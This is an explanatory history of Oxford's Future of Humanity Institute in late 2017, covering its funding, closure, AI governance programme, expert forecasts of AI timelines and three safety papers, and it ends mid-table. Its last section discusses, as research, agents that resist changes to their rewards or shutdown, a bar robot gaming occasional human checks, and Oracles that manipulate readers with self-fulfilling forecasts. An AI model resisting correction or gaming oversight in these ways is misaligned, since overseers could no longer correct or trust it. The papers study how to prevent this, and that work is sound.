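# The Future of Humanity Institute, October to December 2017

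## The institute and its report on the quarter

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied the long-term future of humanity and the risks that could cut it short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and it closed in 2024. In the last three months of 2017, FHI launched a programme on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Its researchers also contributed to three theoretical papers on AI safety, and several researchers were preparing a report on the malicious use of AI.

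James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that a small part of the gift was enough to start FHI and pay a few people for three years. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but Bostrom also recruited from computer science, mathematics and economics. Anders Sandberg, one of his first three researchers, recalls in FHI's own history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that the staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills. Their main subject at first was the ethics of human enhancement.

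AI became the main focus of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) through a book that Bostrom began in 2009. He planned to write about existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its long-term potential, a subject he had published on since the early 2000s. But the chapter on AI outgrew the rest, and the book became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. By Sandberg's account, FHI researchers then received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in 2015, and the European Research Council awarded a further €2 million. In its review of 2016, FHI reported that it had grown by a third that year, and by the middle of 2017 it had secured 50% more office space.

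The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) divided its work into four areas, which the *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) defines. Macrostrategy was the search for the considerations that shape what is at stake in humanity's future. AI safety was computer science research on techniques for building safer AI systems. AI strategy, which FHI later also called AI governance, was the study of how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends will affect the development of advanced AI. Biorisk was work with institutions around the world to reduce the danger from especially harmful pathogens.

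### Money and closure

The largest funder in these years was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended £1,620,452 (then $1,995,425) in general support, when FHI was spending about £1 million a year. FHI planned to add £1 million of it to its reserves, which stood at about £327,000, and spend the rest on new junior staff. Most of FHI's income came from academic grants, which arrive irregularly. With reserves covering more than a year's costs, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting to hear about the next grant. FHI also reported £88,922 from Open Philanthropy to hire Piers Millett for its work on biosecurity.

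Open Philanthropy published its doubts about FHI along with the grant. It thought that FHI's junior researchers worked without much supervision, and that Bostrom did a large share of the institute's most important work while his salary already came from other sources. Extra funds might therefore achieve less than they seemed to. The funder also thought that FHI had little experience of policy analysis and limited technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology. Several items in FHI's account of late 2017 are relevant to those last two points, and part of the grant went to the new governance programme.

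Open Philanthropy made a much bigger commitment in July 2018. Its *Future of Humanity Institute* grant page gives a total of up to £13,428,434 over three years. The funder had committed $12,250,810 of this when it last revised the figure in January 2021, and the rest depended on successful hiring. The largest parts were for a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the grant was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI reached about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, but Sandberg writes that much of the 2018 money remained unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped it.

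The faculty froze the Future of Humanity Institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the institute's closing statement. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was a lack of operational capacity to manage it.

### The update of January 2018

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported on its work every three months. Its short account of October to December 2017, titled "Quarterly Update Winter 2017" (hereafter the Q4 update), appeared in January 2018. The Q4 update opens with the launch of the Governance of AI Program, under Bostrom and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and then turns to biology.

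In December, four FHI researchers went to Geneva for the annual United Nations meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. FHI hosted a side event there on global catastrophic biological risks to encourage international cooperation on biosafety. FHI did not name the four researchers, describe who attended or claim any result. The event followed related work in the previous quarter, when FHI researchers published three papers in the journal *Health Security* and Finland's president, Sauli Niinistö, spoke to the UN General Assembly about reducing biorisks after taking FHI's advice.

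The same month, FHI held a lunch on AI safety at NIPS, the main annual conference on machine learning, in Long Beach, California. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, helped organise the lunch, which FHI described as well attended. Owain Evans and Jan Leike, who both held FHI posts, presented safety research at a workshop on aligned AI, and Dafoe spoke on governance at a workshop on computer security. Sandberg explains that FHI members began going to AI conferences regularly, and publishing at them, partly because many practitioners doubted that AI safety contained any real science.

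The next item was that "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?", FHI's survey of AI experts, placed 16th on Altmetric's list of the 100 most discussed papers of 2017 in all fields. Altmetric is a company that tracks how much discussion academic papers attract, so the ranking is little evidence of whether the experts' forecasts were good.

The Q4 update ended with two research papers and a notice of vacancies. FHI was still taking applications for two internships, one in AI policy and governance and one in AI safety and reinforcement learning. It also invited researchers and administrators to apply to the new programme, and it expected to announce more posts soon, some in technical AI safety. Its main funder had found that it lacked depth in these areas.

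### A survey of reinforcement learning

The first of the two papers, *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2017), reviews the methods by which a machine can learn from trial and error. Miles Brundage, an FHI researcher, wrote it with three others. FHI's own safety researchers were working on such systems in 2017.

The learner in reinforcement learning is the *agent*. At each time step $t$ the agent observes the state of its environment, $s_t$, and takes an action, $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives a number, the reward $r_{t+1}$. The rule that fixes this number for each combination of state, action and next state is the *reward function*. The agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, is its rule of conduct: for any state, the policy gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. (It has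 nothing to do with government policy.) *Reinforcement learning* is the process by which the agent improves its policy so as to collect as much reward as it can. In a run of $T$ steps, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of the return,

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}, \qquad \pi^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi} \mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds only 0.81 to the return.

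Arulkumaran and colleagues illustrate the difficulties with a robot that has to find its way through a building. Its designers can estimate the distance to the goal and use that as the reward, but they don't know which movements will get it there, so the robot has to learn by trial and error. What it sees depends on where it goes. When it reaches a dead end after several junctions, it has to work out which turn was the mistake. Specialists call this the credit assignment problem. The reward is the only signal the robot learns from, so it can't learn that its designers care about something they forgot to include in the reward function.

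Algorithms look for a good policy in two main ways. Some estimate the return from each action in each state and choose the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly, and hybrids do both. Older versions of all these methods could handle only problems with few variables. The "deep" in the title refers to neural networks with many layers, which can reduce something as complicated as an image to a compact description that the algorithm can use. The two great successes in the survey are a system that learned to play a range of Atari video games at a superhuman level from the pixels alone, and AlphaGo, which beat a human world champion at Go. Leike, who spoke at the NIPS workshop, helped to create a later and far more widely used descendant, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a system's answers provide the reward. Ough notes that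 every major large language model now depends on it.

### Armstrong's bet

The other paper is philosophical, and its central idea was several years old by then. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks how someone should act when she can't tell which of several identical copies of herself she is. His main example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put her to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin fell tails, they then wipe her memory of that day and wake her again on Tuesday, so she never knows on waking which day it is. "Halfers" hold that she should then give heads a probability of 1/2, because she always knew that she would wake and has learned nothing. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. Armstrong doesn't try to settle this dispute and instead offers her a bet: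 at every awakening she may pay £$x$ for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. The highest price she should accept depends on how she values the gains of her awakened selves. If she adds them up, she gains $2(1-x)$ after tails, because she buys twice, and loses $x$ after heads. The expected total is $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1-x) - \frac{1}{2}x = 1 - \frac{3}{2}x$, so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she cares about the average gain per awakened self, tails is worth only $1-x$ and the expected value is $\frac{1}{2} - x$, so she should buy only below £1/2. She therefore bets like a thirder if she adds and like a halfer if she averages, although in both cases she believes the coin is fair and hasn't settled what probability to assign on waking.

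Philosophers had used bets on this problem before, mostly to show that one of the two camps would lose money and must therefore be wrong. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) likewise compares how halfers and thirders fare in various decision problems to try to learn which belief is correct. Armstrong objects that such arguments rest on an unstated assumption about how much Beauty values her other selves, and that once she has settled this, the disputed probability makes no difference to her decisions. His own solution assumes that Beauty is able on Sunday to commit her later selves to a plan. For selfish Beauties, who care nothing for their copies, he also needs the principle that only the possible joint decisions and their payoffs matter. He concedes that causal decision theorists, who count only what an act itself brings about, could reject this principle.

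The theory bears on FHI's main subject through the "doomsday argument", which holds that we should expect extinction sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests, because we would otherwise be improbably early among all the humans who will ever live. Armstrong concludes that his approach removes this extra reason for fear. Research on the wider problem continues. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether a causal decision theorist with suitably altered beliefs about her own location could follow the plan she would have chosen in advance.

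### What FHI had already reported, and what it left out

The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) had already reported both papers before January 2018, in its "Quarterly Update Autumn 2017", which covers July to September (Q3). The expert survey had also come out earlier in 2017. The Q4 update therefore mentions no paper that FHI researchers first released between October and December.

The change in format may be part of the explanation. In the Q3 update FHI gave a few lines on what each of seventeen people was doing, from Bostrom to a newly arrived intern. These entries included work in progress, such as the unfinished report on the misuse of AI, which is mentioned in Brundage's entry. FHI also announced that two people central to its operations were leaving: Kyle Scott, for the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and Niel Bowerman, assistant director since 2015, for a pilot project on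 the US government's capacity to make decisions about AI policy. In the Q4 update FHI dropped the individual entries and named nobody who had joined or left. It mentioned neither the misuse report, which it later announced in a separate post, nor the three theoretical papers on safety. People may still have joined or left that quarter, and the short list of papers doesn't measure how much the researchers did.

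A private donor's long review of the year's AI safety research, published in December 2017, also has little on FHI, because the institute had asked to be left out. The review was meant to help other donors compare what each organisation had produced with what it had spent. The reviewer complied with some regret, called FHI's list of publications impressive, and wrote that the institute would otherwise have been a strong candidate for donations, depending on its need for money. The reviewer commented on only a few pieces of work, including "Trial without Error", a paper by Evans and others in which a second program learns to recognise and block catastrophic actions while a reinforcement learning agent trains. The reviewer was most impressed that the researchers had concluded their own method would not scale up. The reviewer disclosed having friends at FHI and having once applied for a job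 there.

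## The Governance of AI Program

AI safety was already one of FHI's main research subjects when the institute formed an AI governance team in late 2017. According to Sandberg, FHI had come to think that even a full technical solution might not be enough, because getting people to develop and use AI safely poses separate problems. A company may know how to make its system safe but skip the work if a rival is close behind. "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race, in which a winner-take-all prize can push competitors to rush.

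Dafoe made a related argument at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017. He conjectured that developers could align an AI system with their intentions fairly easily if they had enough time to test the finished system, much as drug companies test a drug, but that it would be almost impossible without that time. If that is right, a lot depends on whether developers have the time and incentive to run the tests, which a better algorithm would not give them. He called the conjecture only plausible and pointed out that it applies only to a developer who already knows what the system should do. It does not address whether people could agree on what that is.

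### From Yale to Oxford

The programme grew out of two groups. One was Bostrom's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which began in 2015 according to *Governing AI* (Creighton, 2018), or in 2016 according to Sandberg. The other was a group studying the global politics of AI that Dafoe had set up at Yale, where he was then an assistant professor. In 2017 he took a year's sabbatical to work at FHI. The institute reported that between July and September he was organising its strategy team with Carrick Flynn, writing a research agenda, and studying international cooperation on AI and the effects of openness in AI development.

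The programme launched in the next quarter. In its announcement, the Future of Humanity Institute said the programme would track current uses of AI in politics, justice, the economy and cybersecurity, but concentrate on more advanced future systems. Its stated aim was to steer the development of AI "toward the common good".

The programme's successor, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has given more than one founding date. On its website, GovAI dates the Yale group to 2016, the Oxford programme to 2017 and the Centre itself to 2018. The 2018 change was mostly one of name. GovAI (2018) wrote in that year's report that it now called itself a "Center" to signal its growth, and it remained part of FHI. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the director writes that the organisation began ten years ago, which fits only the group at Yale.

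### The first team and its evidence to Parliament

Sandberg illustrates the launch with a photograph of nine people: Bostrom, Dafoe, Flynn, Ben Garfinkel, Jade Leung, Baobao Zhang, Tanya Singh, Roxanne Heston and Laura Pomarius. FHI had described the work of several of them in its Q3 update. Flynn, a Yale law graduate who had first come to FHI as a volunteer doing office chores, worked on surveillance, how countries might coordinate research, and whether advanced AI would leave power with one actor or several. Garfinkel was looking for historical cases that could inform the international governance of AI, and wrote about the political significance of blockchains. Leung, a new doctoral student in international relations, was reading about how governments had handled earlier technologies. Zhang, a doctoral student at Yale, surveyed public opinion on AI and its regulation. Tamay Besiroglu, an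 intern who isn't in the photograph, built game-theoretic models of AI races to see which interventions might make them less dangerous.

Dafoe and Miles Brundage also wrote FHI's evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. FHI listed the submission among Dafoe's activities but did not summarise its advice. The committee also received evidence from two centres closely related to FHI. Simon Beard of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge made a submission with help from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence sent its own. Brundage spoke to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI on 11 September.

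### Dafoe's talk at NIPS

Dafoe's *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for machine-learning researchers, is the fullest statement of the programme's thinking from the quarter. Dafoe defined the governance problem as that of "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" that best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI. He began by explaining that people who study a technology's risks needn't think that it does more harm than good, or even that the risks are probable, only that attention could reduce them.

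Dafoe briefly covered problems his audience already knew, such as unfair algorithms in hiring and lending, then turned to more extreme ones that might come from AI not much better than what existed at the time. Machines could replace workers on a large scale instead of making them more productive. AI companies might turn out to be natural global monopolies, since the research is expensive and serving one more customer costs almost nothing. Governments could combine mass surveillance with persuasion tailored to each citizen, or use autonomous weapons for repression. Better intelligence, drones and cyberattacks could expose a country's nuclear forces to a first strike, and automated systems could escalate a crisis on their own. He also mentioned AI's general military advantages and accidents in critical systems that depend on it.

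Competition could make many of these problems worse. Dafoe quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, who had warned that January of a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. Hassabis expected this to be especially hard to prevent among national governments.

Nobody knew when these developments in AI would happen, and Dafoe described three mistakes people can make about them: being too sure that a particular development will come, being too sure that it won't, and concluding that there is no point in studying something so uncertain. The last is probably the most tempting for a careful scientist, but a one-in-ten chance of something enormous is a reason to prepare. He wanted researchers to look for measurable signs that would give some warning. A machine that beats humans at every task would come too late to be such a sign, because the important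 changes would already have happened. He expected transformative abilities to appear first in narrow fields with plenty of data or good simulations, such as finance, cyber operations and surveillance.

Dafoe divided the research into three parts. The *technical landscape* covers how fast AI is improving, what drives that improvement and how much it takes to make AI safe. *AI politics* covers what governments, companies and the public want from AI and how their interests conflict, including what would happen if someone made a breakthrough tomorrow. *AI governance*, in this narrower sense, covers which institutions would serve humanity best and how to create them. The precedents he listed ranged from the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, to CERN, the European physics laboratory. He asked the machine-learning researchers to help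 above all with the technical part.

### What safety might cost

One item in the technical part, which Dafoe set out in an appendix to the slides, connects that part directly to policy. He called it the "safety production function", after the economist's term for the relation between inputs and outputs. Opinions on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe ran from "engineers will have to solve it anyway" to a comparison with a moon landing attempted without a single test launch. Between these views, Dafoe put the extra cost of safety at 10% of the cost of development if the problem is not too hard, 100% if it is hard and 1000% if it is extremely hard.

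He didn't attach a policy to each figure, but a little arithmetic shows why they call for different ones. Suppose that a system costs $C$ to develop without safety work and that safety adds a fraction $s$, so that the safe version costs $(1+s)C$. A developer who skips the work then saves a share

$$\frac{s}{1+s}$$

of the full price, which is 9%, 50% and 91% in the three cases. Now take a company worth £5 billion and a system with $C$ = £1 billion. Say that the unsafe version has a 10% chance of causing an accident that ruins the company and does £1,000 billion of damage to everyone else, and that safety work would remove this chance. The work is worth up to £0.5 billion to the company, which can't lose more than it has, and about £100 billion to society. (The numbers are invented, but any accident much larger than the company would give the same pattern.)

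At +10%, safety costs £0.1 billion, and the company should pay for it out of self-interest. Governments would mainly need to make sure that developers understand the danger, and could leave much of the rest to technical standards and liability for damage. At +100%, safety costs £1 billion. Society would still gain a hundred times that, but the company would lose by paying, and would lose more if a careless competitor undercut it. A voluntary code would not be enough, so the rule has to bind every serious competitor, with inspections and with penalties large enough to make paying worthwhile. At +1000%, safety costs £10 billion, twice what the company is worth. A law that required the work would end the project, while a developer in a country without the law could build the unsafe version for an eleventh of the price. The realistic choices are then for many countries to fund a joint project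 or to agree not to build the system yet. Either would need an international agreement that its members would have strong reasons to break.

Dafoe's appendix also covered dimensions other than cost, including when safety work can be done. If it can be done alongside development, it need not cause a long delay even if it is expensive. If it can begin only when the system is finished, as in the conjecture about testing, a careful developer needs a lead over its rivals. Dafoe also asked whether anyone can demonstrate that a system is safe. If not, inspectors can't enforce the rule in the +100% case, and governments can't check whether others are keeping a treaty.

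### The expert survey

For evidence on timing, Dafoe used FHI's survey of AI experts, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which he had helped to run. In May and June 2016, the survey team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS or at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so that it wouldn't attract only people with strong views. Respondents had studied in similar places to a sample of non-respondents, but averaged fewer citations (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small.

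Most respondents were asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers built a curve from each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45, or by about 2061. Other respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Their average reached a 50% chance only after 122 years.

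That gap is hard to defend, since a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job. Grace, Stewart and colleagues found it again in later surveys and couldn't explain it (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Respondents asked about jobs had first considered four specific occupations and tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made automation seem further off. They may also have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, although the question was only about feasibility. Respondents also gave later dates when asked for the probability by a certain year than when asked for the year by which a certain probability would be reached.

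The survey is therefore weak evidence for any particular date, but Dafoe's argument did not depend on one. In Boston he argued that a 10 to 20% chance of such machines within 10 or 20 years was more than enough to justify serious preparation, and most of the objections to the median do not undermine this argument. He also cited the answers about consequences. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and a much higher probability to good outcomes. Forty-eight percent of respondents thought that society should prioritize research on reducing AI's risks more than it did.

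### Later surveys and what AI has done since

Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, the last time with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. The years in which the average forecast reached 50% were:

| Survey | All tasks | All jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast for all tasks moved by one year over the first six years, then by thirteen over the next year, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. To address the gap between the columns, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests merging the two questions and reporting a range, with a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range conveys the uncertainty better than a single year but is less useful for planning. *Artificial General Intelligence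 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may also over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, since optimists may be more likely to enter it.

The 2016 respondents had also predicted dates for 32 narrower milestones, and their forecasts were fairly accurate over the first seven years. Levermore (2023) judged that they had expected nine of the milestones to happen by March 2023 and that ten had. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, a measure of error on which 0 is perfect and a constant answer of 50% gets 0.25. Moving all the dates substantially earlier or later would have made the score worse.

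More recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs, such as one that sorts a list, by about 2024. By the start of 2026, according to Garfinkel in GovAI's annual report, people with no technical background were producing complex software with AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' predictions with the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, and that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, had done even worse. For example, in April and May 2026, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, AI would be able to complete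 with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median prediction was 3.4 hours, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The same panel's median date for artificial general intelligence was nevertheless 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That is later than the 2023 survey's date of 2047, even though the panel's definition covers only non-physical work and so should be easier to meet. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, so the comparison doesn't show that AI researchers have become more cautious.

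Forecasts about AI research itself have changed the most. In 2016 the median forecast for automating the job of an AI researcher was between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where the respondents had studied. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think it likely that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. They are a small group of forecasters who published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in their model. But researchers' attitudes have also shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

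### The research agenda and the move out of Oxford

In 2018 Dafoe published "AI Governance: A Research Agenda", which he had been drafting in 2017. It was mainly a long list of questions that might prove decisive, written for researchers new to the field, with a guide to the existing literature. GovAI had five full-time researchers by the end of that year. Jeffrey Ding had written a report on China's AI strategy with an index for comparing countries' AI potential, and Garfinkel and Dafoe had studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. The group's members had also done much of the work on the misuse report. Leung told Creighton in 2018 that the team had no near-term policy recommendations that were robust and concrete enough, because the uncertainty was too great.

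The group grew into FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. Sandberg writes that it left to escape the bureaucratic restrictions of the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen FHI's hiring the year before. His history gives the institute's side, and he says it isn't unbiased. The administrative separation seems to have taken longer, since GovAI describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organisation and completed its first audit that year.

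GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff, including visitors. It moved its British office from Oxford to London in April. Its three-month fellowships drew 18,000 applications for 81 places, and about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. The research now centres on threats to security from general-purpose AI, and includes work on companies' safety policies, regulation and the effects of AI on employment.

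Some of it is far more specific than anything in the 2017 slides. Luca Righetti, for instance, estimated that if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That increase would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Outside experts and superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, with wide uncertainty.

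Garfinkel is now GovAI's director. Leung advises the British prime minister on AI and is chief technology officer of the government's AI Security Institute.

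## Three papers on what AI systems are given to want

In November and December 2017, Stuart Armstrong posted three theoretical papers on how to give an AI system a goal that doesn't set it against the people who run it. Even a careful developer with no rivals would face this problem. Dafoe's group, by contrast, studied how companies and governments would behave around advanced AI. The Q4 update left out all three papers. Sören Mindermann, also at FHI, co-wrote one of them, and Xavier O'Rourke joined Armstrong for later versions of the other two.

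### Paying an agent not to care

An agent that maximises a reward function usually has a reason to stop people from changing it. Suppose it expects to collect 10 if the function stays as it is and 4 if people replace it. Resisting the change is then worth 6 to the agent. Designers could try to write "let us correct you" into the function itself, but that is hard to do, especially if they don't fully understand what the function already rewards. Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, leaves the function alone and adds a payment. If the agent receives 6 at the moment of the change, it expects 10 either way and has no motive to resist. If the new function were worth 15, the agent would have a motive to provoke the change, and subtracting 5 would remove it. In general the payment is

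$$C = V^*(R) - V(R'),$$

where $V^*(R)$ is what the agent would expect from then on if it kept the old function $R$ and pursued it as well as possible, and $V(R')$ is what it expects under the new function $R'$. Armstrong calls $C$ a corrective reward; others call it compensatory. He proves that an agent paid in this way pursues $R$ as well as it can until the change and $R'$ as well as it can afterwards, when the payment is already in the past. The sums come from the agent's own estimates, so the method works even if those estimates are wrong, and the designers need not understand $R$ in detail.

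Armstrong calls this goal "seamless transition" and sets out two others. With "event-dependent rewards", an agent's reward depends on an event, such as a person pressing a button, but the agent has no motive to influence that event. "Effective disbelief" makes an agent act as if an event will never happen. A simple way to do this is to give the agent the same reward whenever the event occurs, whatever it does. For example, an agent whose winnings and losses count only if a coin lands tails will bet on tails at any odds, as if it thought heads were impossible.

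The revised paper gives the example of a robot that puts wristbands on guests who look old enough to drink, then serves drinks. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. A human checks the ID of one guest in a hundred, corrects any mistake and deducts a point for it. The robot does best by giving everyone a wristband, which earns it 0.99 points per guest on average, against about 0.50 for following its honest judgement of their age. The remedy is to count the robot's rewards only when a human checks. The robot then acts as if a check is always coming, so it gains nothing from a false wristband and gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough.

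### Carey's objection

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, tested ways to make an agent *corrigible*, or roughly, willing to accept correction. A corrigible agent shuts down when told to, neither blocks the shutdown button nor presses it itself, and builds other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Other researchers had argued that an agent unsure of what people value will obey such commands without special rewards, because a command is evidence about their values. Carey replied that this works only if the agent interprets the evidence correctly. In his example, there is a one-in-ten chance that a programming error has put a wrong sign in the agent's reward function. A faulty agent ignores the shutdown command, and in half of those cases the humans lose 50 points, while the most they can gain is 2. As a result, no strategy available to the humans has a positive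 expected value.

Carey therefore looked at safeguards that might still work in a faulty agent, including an early form of Armstrong's compensatory reward. In what he calls a very naive version, an agent that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected from carrying on, calculated once it has reached a point where people can press the button. The agent may be able to avoid that point, and it will do so if it gains even slightly, perhaps because it can put the button's hardware to another use. If avoiding that point would leave it slightly worse off, it lets people shut it down. Carey calls this brittle because a tiny difference in reward decides whether the safeguard works.

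The designers could raise the reward to match what the agent would get from its best way of escaping, but the two options would then be equally good and the agent might choose either. Carey considers telling the agent to follow the human whenever there is a tie. It would then have to ask for instructions at every step that could affect its chance of being shut down. That defeats the purpose of letting it act by itself, and Carey left the problem unsolved.

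Armstrong, who thanks Carey in his paper, deals with a related weakness in the December version. An exactly indifferent agent would be content to delete itself and hand control to another agent that pursues the old function for ever. To give it a reason to keep the arrangement, he reduces the amount subtracted by a small fraction $\epsilon$:

$$C_\epsilon = V^*(R) - (1-\epsilon)V(R').$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent in the first example receives 6.4 and expects 10.4 in all, so it would lose 0.4 by dismantling the arrangement. But it would still do so for a side benefit of 0.5, and a larger $\epsilon$ makes it start working towards the new function too early. Adding $\epsilon$ also doesn't help much with shutdown, because if an agent expects zero after it is switched off, multiplying that by $\epsilon$ still gives zero. The formula in the revised paper has no $\epsilon$.

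The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proposed a different way to avoid the tie. An agent that is indifferent between two options will switch for the smallest bonus, but an agent that doesn't rank them at all need not. Someone who can't rank two careers, for example, usually still can't when one of them pays £10 more. In 2024 Thornley and others trained small agents in simple grid worlds to choose at random between an earlier and a later shutdown, while pursuing their goal effectively in whatever time they had. Armstrong had hoped for an agent that goes beyond indifference and actively helps people to correct it.

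### An Oracle that nobody reads

An Oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, but its answers can still affect the world. If it is rewarded for accurate predictions, it may learn to make predictions that come true because people read them. Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, gives an example with company profits. If people read the forecast, the actual profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would otherwise have made 6 and the Oracle forecasts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 and the forecast is wrong. If the Oracle forecasts 10.5, the company makes 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5 and the forecast is correct, so an Oracle trained on published forecasts could learn to exaggerate.

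Armstrong's solution is to hide a small, random share of the answers from everyone. An automatic system stores each hidden answer and later rewards the Oracle for how accurate it turned out to be. The reward is zero for any answer that people read. The Oracle therefore gains nothing by influencing its readers, and its best answer is the one that would be correct if nobody read it, which is 6 for the company above.

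The method suits questions with a precise answer that a machine can check later, where people want to know what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. It works for warnings, for example, because their readers hope to prevent what they predict. It doesn't suit questions about what will happen once everyone has read the answer. People also lose the hidden answers, and they must wait for events to settle each of those questions before using the Oracle again. The Oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if the system hides 1% of them, it learns from about one question in a hundred. It must also be designed to maximize only its reward for the current question, or it could use one answer to prepare for a later reward.

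For questions that need human judgement, Armstrong suggests an Oracle whose answers people do read, but which can only choose from a list too short for it to send a manipulative message. It could pick the most promising of a thousand research projects. People would fund its choice and another project picked at random, and reward the Oracle if its choice did better. Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have studied how forecasts can change the outcomes they predict, which they call "performative prediction".

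### What a person's choices reveal

Neither method explains where a good reward function comes from. One approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, is to watch what people do and work out what they want. Most versions assume that people act rationally, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to work out both what someone wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* that the machine can't separate the two from her behaviour alone.

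They describe a person with a reward function $R$, which gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1 and represents what she wants. Her policy $\pi$ is what she does in each situation. Her planner $p$ covers everything that leads from $R$ to $\pi$, including her reasoning, biases and forgetfulness. Mathematically, the planner is a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy, and a pair $(p, R)$ fits the person if

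$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Take Anna, who always chooses the lift over the stairs and cake over fruit. At least three pairs fit her perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine should do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | $R$: 1 for lift and cake, 0 for stairs and fruit | Bring cake |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | $-R$: −1 for lift and cake, 0 for stairs and fruit | Keep cake away from her |
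| Indifferent: takes the lift and the cake whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |

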